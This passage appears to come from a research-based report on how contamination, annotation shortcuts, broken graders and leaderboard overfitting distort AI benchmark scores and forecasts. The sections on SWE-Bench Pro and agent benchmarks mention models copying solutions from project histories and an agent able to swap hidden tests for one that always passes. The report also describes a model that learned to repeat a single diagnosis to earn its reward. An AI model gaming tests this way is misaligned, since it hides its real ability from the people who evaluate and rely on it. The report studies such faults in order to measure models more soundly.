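| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 |
| Mistral Small | 79.0% | 76.8% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | -0.1 |
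| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | -1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | -2.2 |

Models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time hardly dropped. Even the models that dropped had real skill, since Phi-2 lost about six points but still solved half of the new problems.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues doubt that the company kept the test out of the training data for that model alone, so they suspect that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test. By the formula above, even a model that had memorised a fifth of the test would drop by only two points if its skill were 90%, so the absence of a drop is also weak evidence that the training data didn't include the test.

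Contamination probably doesn't fully explain the drops either. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability, a sign that they had trained on it, tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd's score dropped by 7.2 points even though it gave the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models' published training data contained a few GSM8K problems, yet their scores hardly dropped. Developers can also overfit a model to a test without training on the test itself, by collecting similar problems to train on or keeping whichever version of the model scores best.

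*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of comparison and applied it to harder maths. A language model turns each old problem into a template, plus one program that picks new values and another that computes the answer. The second program must give the original answer when it is run on the original values. Experts then checked all 220 competition-level problems. These are the average scores of 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

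| Test | Original problems | Fresh versions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | 0.71 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | 0.88 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | 0.81 |

AIME is a well-known American school competition, and Beyond-AIME is at least as hard but much less widely used. Scores on Beyond-AIME barely changed when the problems were rewritten, so rewriting alone doesn't seem to make hard problems harder. The drop on AIME 2024 is what the formula would give if the average model had memorised about 48% of the problems. It was twice the drop on AIME 2025, which had been in circulation for less time.

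All 16 models did worse on the fresh versions of both AIME sets, but each set has only 30 original problems, which makes the result less conclusive. If the fresh versions happened to be a little harder, all the models would score lower. This explanation is less likely because versions written by two other language models produced similar drops, though those versions were based on the same 30 problems. A stronger test would include problems published after all the models had finished training.

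*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* made a similar comparison on code and also found large drops. On modified versions of 89 coding tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Kimi still scored higher than DeepSeek. Without a control like Beyond-AIME, it is hard to know how much of the drop came from the modified tasks being harder.

### Practice on the kind of question

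Models can gain as much from practising the test task as from memorising answers. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call such practice "training on the test task" and don't consider it cheating. For example, developers may include questions and answers in the training data, or choose a data mixture because models trained on it do well on benchmarks.

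They compared 56 models trained before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to describe such practices, by fitting

$$A = r + \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N.$$

$A$ is accuracy, $r$ is the score from guessing, $C$ is training compute, and $c_e$ is the point where scores begin to rise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

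The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The gap between older and newer models shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Older models gained much more from the extra training, presumably because newer ones had already trained on many similar questions.

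A second experiment makes it unlikely that newer models led because they had memorised the questions. In the usual version of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the tester compares the probabilities the model gives each complete answer. Newer models had no significant lead on either test in this format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions with lettered options, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Memorising the questions should have helped in both formats. Presenting MMLU without letters removed most of the newer models' lead on that test.

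When models had equal practice for the test, the improvement since November 2023 in what they could achieve with a given amount of compute was about a sixth as large as it was without that adjustment. A forecaster who attributed the whole unadjusted improvement to better training methods would have expected too much from the next generation. Practice also gives smaller gains once every developer does it.

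Giving models the same amount of practice can make it easier to extrapolate their scores across scale. Before practice, older models' MMLU scores stayed near chance until about $10^{22}$ FLOPs. After 64,000 practice questions, the scores began to rise at about $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, roughly a twentieth of the compute. So part of the seemingly sudden new ability is larger models' ability to cope with an unfamiliar format.

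### Giving every model the same practice

The remedy is to train every model on the same practice questions before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, using each benchmark's own training questions. The practice raised the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that they put about 88 of every 100 pairs of models in the same order, up from about 76. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

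A ranking from one benchmark becomes a much better forecast of the ranking on another if the models also get practice on the second. This is useful to a firm that plans to train a model for its own task. A firm that will use the model as it comes should care more about the score without practice, because a model that needs practice will do worse on the job until it gets some. The models compared ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and most tests should rank the largest above the smallest, so the agreement may be weaker among models of similar strength.

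Many benchmarks have no suitable practice questions, and the choice of questions can greatly affect a model's score. When Wang and Heckel trained one model on four different collections of 1,000 examples, its score on a maths test varied by more than 16 points. Their March 2026 paper, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, proposed using reinforcement learning on the test's own questions instead.

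1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
2. It then answers the benchmark's questions many times each, without seeing the correct answers. Training rewards the answer that it gives most often.

The second stage relies on the model's most common answer usually being right. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage on a medical benchmark, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies, because giving the same answer each time earned the reward even when the diagnosis was wrong. The method also doesn't suit programming, where agreement between answers is a poor guide to whether the code works.

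With both stages, the rank correlation between GSM8K and another maths benchmark, MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Models trained on the test's own questions did almost as well on held-out maths questions as on the ones they had practised.

The method also makes some training results look less impressive. Developers had reported that specially trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter maths model beat the original by an average of 27 points. Once all the models had the same practice, the gap nearly vanished. The 27-point gap came from published scores and the smaller one from new tests, so differences in testing may explain some of the change. One version, trained on answers from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead, so extra training can do more than make a model familiar with the test.

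A forecast can also be too low when a model hasn't trained on the test or its format. On a benchmark of hospital cases, the small model Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9%, worse than guessing, and 42.3% after a little training. MedGemma-3-4B went from 69.4% to 86%. A hospital that relied on the first scores would have underestimated what both models could do once trained.

### Is contamination usually too small to matter?

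Contamination can have a large effect on scores when a test is both hard and widely known, as the average drop of 14 points on AIME 2024 shows. The best argument for ignoring it is that the leading models hardly dropped on GSM1k, which was a reasonable argument for those models and that test. But those models were already solving 80% to 90% of the problems, so they had little to gain from memory.

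If every model has memorised the same share of a test, contamination raises their scores without changing their ranking. For example, two models that would otherwise score 50% and 60% will score 65% and 72% if both have memorised 30% of the answers. The better model's lead shrinks from ten points to seven.

The rank can change when one model has memorised more than another. Suppose the better model has skill $a$ and has memorised nothing, while the other has skill $b$ and has memorised a share $m$. The weaker model comes out ahead if

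$$m(1-b) > a - b.$$

If the real gap between two models is two points and the weaker model's real score $b$ is 50%, it can overtake the stronger one by memorising just over 4% of the questions. If $b$ is 90%, it must memorise more than 20%. Rankings of closely matched models are therefore the least reliable. Math-Shepherd led Mistral Small by 3.6 points on GSM8K but trailed it by 1.4 points on GSM1k. That deficit could be chance, but the lead disappeared, and the same thing happened with a differently worded prompt.

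A single model's rank can change a lot even when the rank correlation is high. Cheng, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 on AIME 2024, yet GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth. Ranks can also change without any sign of memorisation. The average score on GSM8K hardly moved, yet its rank correlation was the lowest, probably because the test is nearly saturated.

The most dramatic recorded change in rank is less certain than it looks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four models on 20 benchmarks and let each one keep writing after it answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other test questions with their answers, including 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K. Marking all of these questions wrong lowered its average score from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

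But a model might have solved many of those questions without having seen them. On GSM8K, the penalty left only 19.9% of the questions that could still count, and ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. ERNIE had therefore answered about 86% of the remaining questions correctly. Its true skill could be close to that figure, or much lower if it had also memorised questions that it didn't write out in full. Finding out would require testing it on new questions.

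## What happens when a test can be passed or failed for the wrong reasons?

A model can score well on a test without the skill the test is meant to measure if something about the questions gives the answers away, even if the model has never seen those questions before. A model can also have the skill but score badly because the grader rejects good answers. The score alone doesn't reveal either problem, so a forecaster has to look at the questions and the grading.

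### Clues in the wording of SNLI

SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference) was one of the first large tests of whether a model understands how sentences relate. Each item pairs two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model has to determine whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral).

The makers paid crowd workers to write the hypotheses. Each worker saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis says there are at least three people, the neutral one says she is supporting her family, and the contradiction says she is not taking money.

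Workers who wrote many such sentences fell into habits. For entailments they chose vaguer words, such as "animal" for a dog or "outdoors" for a beach. For neutral sentences they added a reason or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". For contradictions they used "no" and "nobody", or said someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. Even "cat" was a clue to a contradiction, because so many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, as their example turned two running dogs into "animals outdoors". Researchers call such accidental patterns, left by the people who wrote or labelled a test, annotation artifacts.

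Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess the label from the hypothesis alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a successor with more varied texts, it got about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label. Even the words that best predicted the label were rare, so the classifier must have combined many small clues.

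This result doesn't show whether models given both sentences relied on the clues. To find out, the researchers called an SNLI item easy if the classifier had got it right and hard if it hadn't, then tested three strong models of the time.

| Model | All items | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

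A forecast that these models would score as well on items without helpful clues would have been about 15 points too high, though it would have ranked the models correctly. The hard items may also understate the models' skill, because on some of them the clues point to the wrong label, which penalises a model that gives the clues any weight.

Artifacts are difficult to remove afterwards. If the makers deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a clue to the other two groups instead. Having a language model write the items doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses alone got 72% on SNLI and 88% on items written by GPT-4. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) found that simple features of the text can predict answers on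 newer language-model benchmarks too.

### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

Some shortcuts depend on both the premise and the hypothesis, so a classifier given only the hypothesis can't detect them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI chose entailment whenever the premise contained all of the hypothesis's words. In MNLI's training data, 2,158 examples supported this rule and 261 contradicted it, so following it would give the right answer on 89% of these examples.

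They built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs, to test for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. These invented examples follow the pattern of the pairs where the shortcut fails.

| The model assumes entailment if the hypothesis is | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The nurse was thanked by the pilot. | The nurse thanked the pilot. |
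| an unbroken string of words from the premise | The nurse near the pilot waved. | The pilot waved. |
| a complete clause of the premise | If the nurse left, the pilot waved. | The nurse left. |

The language model BERT, which led the field at the time, scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, BERT and three other models were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the correct answer. When the shortcut gave the wrong answer, they mostly scored below 10%, while random guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped who did what to whom.

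People also find HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors aren't lopsided in this way. Crowd workers correctly labeled 75% of the entailments and 77% of the other pairs, and three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT with 30,000 extra pairs built like those in HANS. It then scored very well on HANS, while its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. So two models with almost the same MNLI score could behave in nearly opposite ways once the shortcut stopped working. Some of the gain on HANS probably came from practice on the sentence patterns. When the researchers left certain patterns out of the extra training, BERT coped with some of them and scored 0% on others.

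BERT still behaves this way when researchers train it on MNLI alone. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the word-overlap pairs where the shortcut fails. A method that looks for shortcuts and counteracts them in training raised the score on those pairs to 54.3% and lowered the MNLI score by less than a percentage point.

Larger language models do much better on HANS, but unevenly. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested several of them without extra training. The last three columns give accuracy where each shortcut fails.

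| Model | MNLI sample | Word overlap | Unbroken string | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7% | 83.8% | 58.3% | 40.2% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3% | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA2-Chat-13B were less than three points apart on MNLI but about 40 to 50 points apart on HANS. When Yuan and colleagues added an irrelevant true statement such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%.

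A year later, in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on the whole of HANS, while a fine-tuned BERT scored 84% and 52%. The gap between the two tests was nine points for GPT-4o, compared with 32 for BERT. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash became less accurate as sentences grew more complex, at least without extended reasoning. That decline is weaker evidence of a shortcut than BERT's results, because complex sentences are also harder to understand.

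### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Medical images can contain shortcuts that a person wouldn't notice. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, researchers trained models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one collection. The models did well on new images from the same collection but lost half of their predictive performance on a second collection from other hospitals. Training on the second collection and testing on the first gave a similar result.

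Suppose a model is trained to detect a lung disease from X-rays, half from hospital A and half from hospital B. The disease appears in 90% of hospital A's images and 10% of hospital B's. If the model learns to recognise the hospital and ignores the lungs, it will be right 90% of the time, even on held-out images from the same two hospitals, because they contain the same pattern. At a third hospital, where half of the patients are ill, it will do no better than chance.

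*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* suggests some real clues of this kind. A hospital may use one X-ray machine only for its COVID-19 ward, and that machine may leave a recognisable mark on its images. Very ill patients also tend to lie down for an X-ray, while others stand. The researchers removed differences in age and image processing and cropped the images to the lungs, but the models could still tell the image sources apart.

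A lower score at another hospital doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut, because the patients may differ too. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) compared performance across three hospital systems, using 158,323 X-rays. Whatever causes the drop, a model's score on one hospital's images is poor evidence of how it will score at another.

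### When good answers count as wrong

Strong models' answers on MNLI are sometimes marked wrong when the right answer is debatable. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, examined 40 items on which the largest Llama 3.1 model had disagreed with the answer key, and found all 40 open to interpretation. On one of them, 31 of 100 people had chosen the model's answer. As models approach the top score on such a test, their results depend more and more on whether they agree with the answer key in doubtful cases.

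Coding benchmarks have a similar problem. SWE-bench Verified contains narrow tests that programmers on real software projects wrote to check a particular change, not to judge every possible solution.

SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as the replacement in February 2026, has longer and more realistic tasks. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates this audit to July 2026, five months after the recommendation.

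The audit had three parts.

1. An automated filter examined each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, with access to the project's code. A researcher then made the final decision, and judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark).
3. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinion before they looked at the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken (34.1%).

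OpenAI sorted the defects into four kinds.

| Defect | What goes wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand a detail of the code that the instructions don't mention | Too low |
| Underspecified instructions | The instructions leave out a requirement that the tests check and that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes | Too high |
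| Misleading instructions | The instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | Too low |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space but whose hidden test accepted only two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

The true number of broken tasks could be higher, because the two reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main defect for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. The audit's estimate of how often bad solutions pass is therefore less certain than its estimate of how many tasks have some defect.

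The best model's score of 80.3% is surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. It passed 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound ones, so it must have passed at least 56 that were broken. Low-coverage tests account for at most 30 of these. In the remaining 26 or more, the model met a requirement that the instructions had hidden or misstated. By the engineers' figures, there were at least 36 such tasks.

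Lucky guesses could explain some of these passes, but the firm Artificial Analysis found that some models had copied the correct solution from the project's history of changes. It dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026, before OpenAI's audit, and replaced it with Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark. After the change, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests.

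According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve had also audited SWE-Bench Pro and found that its graders gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts reviewed. Datacurve had an interest in finding fault with a rival benchmark, but OpenAI, which had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, reached a similarly negative conclusion.

### Faults in agent benchmarks

Agents carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser, which gives a benchmark's makers more chances to make mistakes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten popular agent benchmarks against two requirements. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt exactly when the agent has completed the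 task.

Seven of the ten benchmarks failed on task validity and seven on outcome validity, so at least four failed on both. Zhu and colleagues chose the benchmarks for their popularity and range, so the proportion may not hold for agent benchmarks in general, and the sizes of the errors are more informative.

- In the airline section of τ-bench, 38% of the tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow customers to change. The grader only checks that the booking stays the same, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.
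- In SWE-Lancer, an agent could replace the hidden tests with one that always passes, and score 100% without doing any of the work.
- KernelBench asks for small programs that run on graphics chips. Its tests varied the numbers in the input but not the input's shape or its layout in memory, which inflated the measured rate of correct programs by 31 points.
- OSWorld has tasks on live websites. By the time of the review, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, and the score of a leading open-source agent was 28 points too low.

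The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer cases show how far an agent could exploit the grading, but they don't show that the agents on the leaderboards did so. The KernelBench and OSWorld errors involved programs and agents that researchers had tested.

Small faults in a test can also change rankings when scores are close. On SWE-bench Verified, agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks with incorrect code, and Zhu and colleagues report that 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were wrong as a result. Passing the tests is also a lower standard than writing code that a project wants. METR found in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that the projects' maintainers would have rejected many of the passing solutions.

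### Which way the forecast goes wrong

Suppose that a share $f$ of a test's tasks will pass any attempt, a share $r$ will reject even good ones, and the grader handles the rest correctly. A model that can do a share $s$ of the tasks will score

$$\text{score} = f + (1 - f - r)s.$$

The table shows an invented series of five yearly models on a test where one or the other fault affects 20% of the tasks.

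| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True skill | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| Score when 20% of tasks pass anything | 52% | 68% | 84% | 96% | 99% |
| Score when 20% of tasks reject good work | 32% | 48% | 64% | 76% | 79% |

Lax tests make forecasts of performance on other work too high and, like memorised answers, raise weak models' scores most. Strict tests make those forecasts too low and hold back the strongest models most. Their scores level off just below 80%, even though they are doing nearly every sound task and may still be improving at harder ones. A forecaster might wrongly conclude that the models can't do a fifth of the work or that progress has stalled. This false plateau probably explains part of the slowdown near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, because METR's time horizons were still growing quickly at the time.

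If $f$ and $r$ stay the same, both faults also make improvement look slower than it is, since only 80% of the tasks respond to skill. But if newer models get better at finding loopholes, $f$ grows and the trend looks too steep. The trend also looks too steep if $r$ shrinks because models learn the hidden requirements of strict tests from their training data. Some of the rise to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro could have come from these changes, but nobody has published the figures needed to say how much.

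A shortcut like word overlap is more misleading, because forecasts of scores on the test itself can still hold. A forecaster in 2019 could have predicted BERT's score on new MNLI items quite accurately, since those items would have contained the same patterns. The forecast would have failed only on sentences where the patterns no longer held.

### Checks that expose these faults

Several inexpensive checks can reveal that a test has such a fault, though each can miss some of them.

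- A partial-input baseline is a simple model that gets only part of each item, such as the hypothesis without the premise. If it beats guessing by a wide margin, the items contain clues. It can't detect shortcuts that need the whole item, like word overlap, and it doesn't show whether a particular model uses the clues. For agents, the equivalent is one that does nothing, which would have exposed the fault in τ-bench at once.
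- Altered items keep the task the same but remove or reverse the suspected shortcut, as HANS does. They show whether a particular model relies on it, but only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of. People should take the altered test too, in case it is simply harder.
- Data from another source, such as a different hospital, can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. A lower score may also have other causes, so this check is better at showing that a forecast would fail than at explaining why.
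- In an item audit, experts read the instructions, the answers and the grading of each task. This is the best way to find good answers that the grader rejects. It is also the most expensive, and reviewers miss things, as they did with SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI points out that auditors can now use AI models to inspect code and run tests on a scale that used to be impractical. An audit helps forecasters most when it lists the faulty items, because forecasters can then recalculate old scores without them. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and argues that every leaderboard should include a second score for any cleaner subset of its tasks.

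## Do hidden test sets make forecasts more reliable?

Developers can overfit a test even if no answers leak and the questions contain no clues, because they learn a little about the answers from each score they get back. Developers have many chances to do this with a static test set, which its makers publish once and reuse for years. A blind test set prevents this by keeping the questions or answers from developers until after the scoring.

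Hidden test sets guard against leaked questions and against tuning models to the test, though such tuning has done less damage to well-known static tests than most researchers expected. A hidden test set can still give a poor forecast if it is small or if its questions differ from the work being forecast.

### How scores alone can reveal answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to climb the leaderboard of a yes-or-no test without knowing anything about the subject.

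1. The contestant submits many sets of random answers and notes each score.
2. The contestant throws away every set that scored below 50%.
3. For each question, the contestant submits the answer that most of the remaining sets gave.

The remaining sets agree with the right answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. On a test with 4,000 answers, luck typically moves a random set's score by 0.8 points, so the sets left after step 2 average about 50.6%. After 500 submissions, the vote would score about 58% on the test but only 50% on new questions. The inflation grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ the number of answers, so four times as many submissions would roughly double it.

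Contestants sometimes adjust their systems to raise their public scores. In a contest to detect Higgs bosons in particle data, one team did this semi-automatically. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the final one.

The best published score can also be too high just because many people have tried. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If 10,000 unrelated systems could each solve half of all such tasks, the luckiest would score about 69%. Real entries resemble one another, so the actual inflation is probably much smaller. Still, hiding the answers doesn't protect a test forever if the organisers keep reporting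 scores on it.

Contest organisers try to stop contestants from tuning their entries to the test. Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, usually releases the test questions and hides the answers. During a contest, its public leaderboard shows scores on one part of the test. The final ranking uses the other part, and contestants don't see those scores until the end. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit. Other contests use new questions in each round, so scores from earlier rounds don't help.

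Blum and Hardt's proposal, the Ladder, gives a contestant a new score only if the entry clearly beats that contestant's previous best, and otherwise repeats the old score. Random guesses then reveal very little about the hidden test set. When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the ranking hardly changed, because there had been little overfitting to remove.

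### Static tests that aged well

By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on ImageNet for almost ten years, so its scores seemed likely to be inflated. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it but stayed in almost the same order. The researchers distinguished three possible causes of the drop: tuning to the old photos, a difference between the old and new photos, and chance. With 10,000 new photos, chance could explain only about one point.

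To separate the other two causes, they compared older and newer models. The newer models came out of more rounds of tuning on the old test. If tuning had inflated their scores, each point gained on the old test should have been worth less than a point on the new one. In fact it was worth slightly more:

$$\text{new score} = 1.11 \times \text{old score} - 20.2.$$

AlexNet, the 2012 winner, scored 56.5% on the old test and 44.0% on the new one, a drop of 12.5 points. The best model on the old test dropped 10.7 points, from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues also found that better models dropped less on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small pictures, where each additional point on the old test corresponded to 1.69 more points on the new one.

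Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to harder photos. Like the makers of ImageNet, they had paid people to pick out the photos in a grid that showed a given object. They then chose photos for the new test in three ways.

| Photos chosen | Average share of people who picked each photo | Average change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test's mix | 73% | -11.8 |
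| From those that at least 70% of people picked | 85% | -3.2 |
| From those that people picked most often | 93% | +2.1 |

All three sets came from the same source and had correct labels, yet average scores differed by 14 points. A forecast of the score level can therefore miss badly because of a choice that few benchmark users would know about. These shares don't explain the whole drop, though. People had picked the old photos about 71% of the time, so the first new set should have been about as easy as the old one.

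The comparison of older and newer models is good evidence against heavy overfitting, but it can't rule out a small amount. Recht and colleagues point out that tuning might have inflated every model's score equally. A harder test can also make each old point worth more than one new point by itself. They found that the scores fit

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old}) + v,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a score into a position on a bell curve, and $u$ and $v$ are fitted numbers. With $u = 1$ and $v = -0.4$, which are invented values, 60% becomes 44% and 80% becomes 67%. The gap between the two models grows from 20 points to 23 simply because the test is harder. A little overfitting by the newer models could have shrunk such a gap without anyone noticing.

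Kaggle's contests allow a cleaner comparison because most split their test questions at random into public and private parts. The two parts differ in difficulty only by chance, so a gap between a system's scores that is larger than chance would explain suggests overfitting. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little or no overfitting overall. Even among the highest-scoring entries, any effect was typically less than one percentage point.

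Most of the exceptions had another fault. One contest used brain recordings from seven people and split the test by person instead of at random. Another had only 500 test examples, 100 of them private.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), by contrast, warns that contestants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. But some of its main examples are the contests with the largest average gaps between public and private scores. These examples show that overfitting can happen, but the survey of 120 contests is better evidence of its frequency.

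Roelofs and colleagues' Kaggle survey compared scores and deliberately left out changes in rank, but *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites it as showing that public scores predicted the final ranking well. When hundreds of entries have nearly the same score, small amounts of noise can reorder them even if nobody has overfitted. The Kaggle study therefore supports forecasts of score levels, while the support for forecasts of rank comes from the ImageNet study.

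Blum and Hardt suggest that heavy reuse of test sets did little harm because developers may check only whether a new model clearly beats the last one, much as the Ladder does. Recht and colleagues add that researchers train similar models in similar ways, so they may have had few distinct models to choose from. The experiments by Recht and colleagues don't show which explanation is more likely.

These studies are less reassuring about language models. The image models and most Kaggle entries learned from training data that the organisers supplied, so the main danger was that developers would tune them to the test. Language models learn from web text that may include the test itself, and some scored up to eight points lower on GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K, than on the original. A hidden test set for language models therefore has to guard against training on the questions as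 well as tuning.

### CASP and AlphaFold

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is probably the most successful blind test in science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and entrants try to predict the shape from the sequence. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes how the contest works.

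1. Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories are about to work out, or have worked out but not made public.
2. They release only the amino acid sequences. Research groups usually have three weeks to send in their predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours.
3. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results.
4. The organisers make all the predictions and analyses public.

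Nobody can train on the answers, because they aren't public when the contest begins, and each round uses new proteins. The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the predicted protein backbone matches the one determined in the laboratory. A score above 50 usually means the overall fold is right, and the assessors consider a prediction that scores above 90 competitive with an experiment.

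In 2020, 97 groups entered the fourteenth round. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 produced predictions competitive with experiments for about two-thirds of the 96 proteins and parts of proteins. Another group scored higher on only four of the 96. For the most difficult targets, the best predictions scored an average of a little over 60 in 2018 and about 85 in 2020.

Those difficult targets had no detectable similarity to any known structure, yet three-quarters of the best predictions for them scored 80 or more. The contest tested whether AlphaFold could handle unfamiliar proteins, as well as whether it had seen the answers. A good score on randomly selected hidden questions would be weaker evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar cases, because the questions may all resemble the training data.

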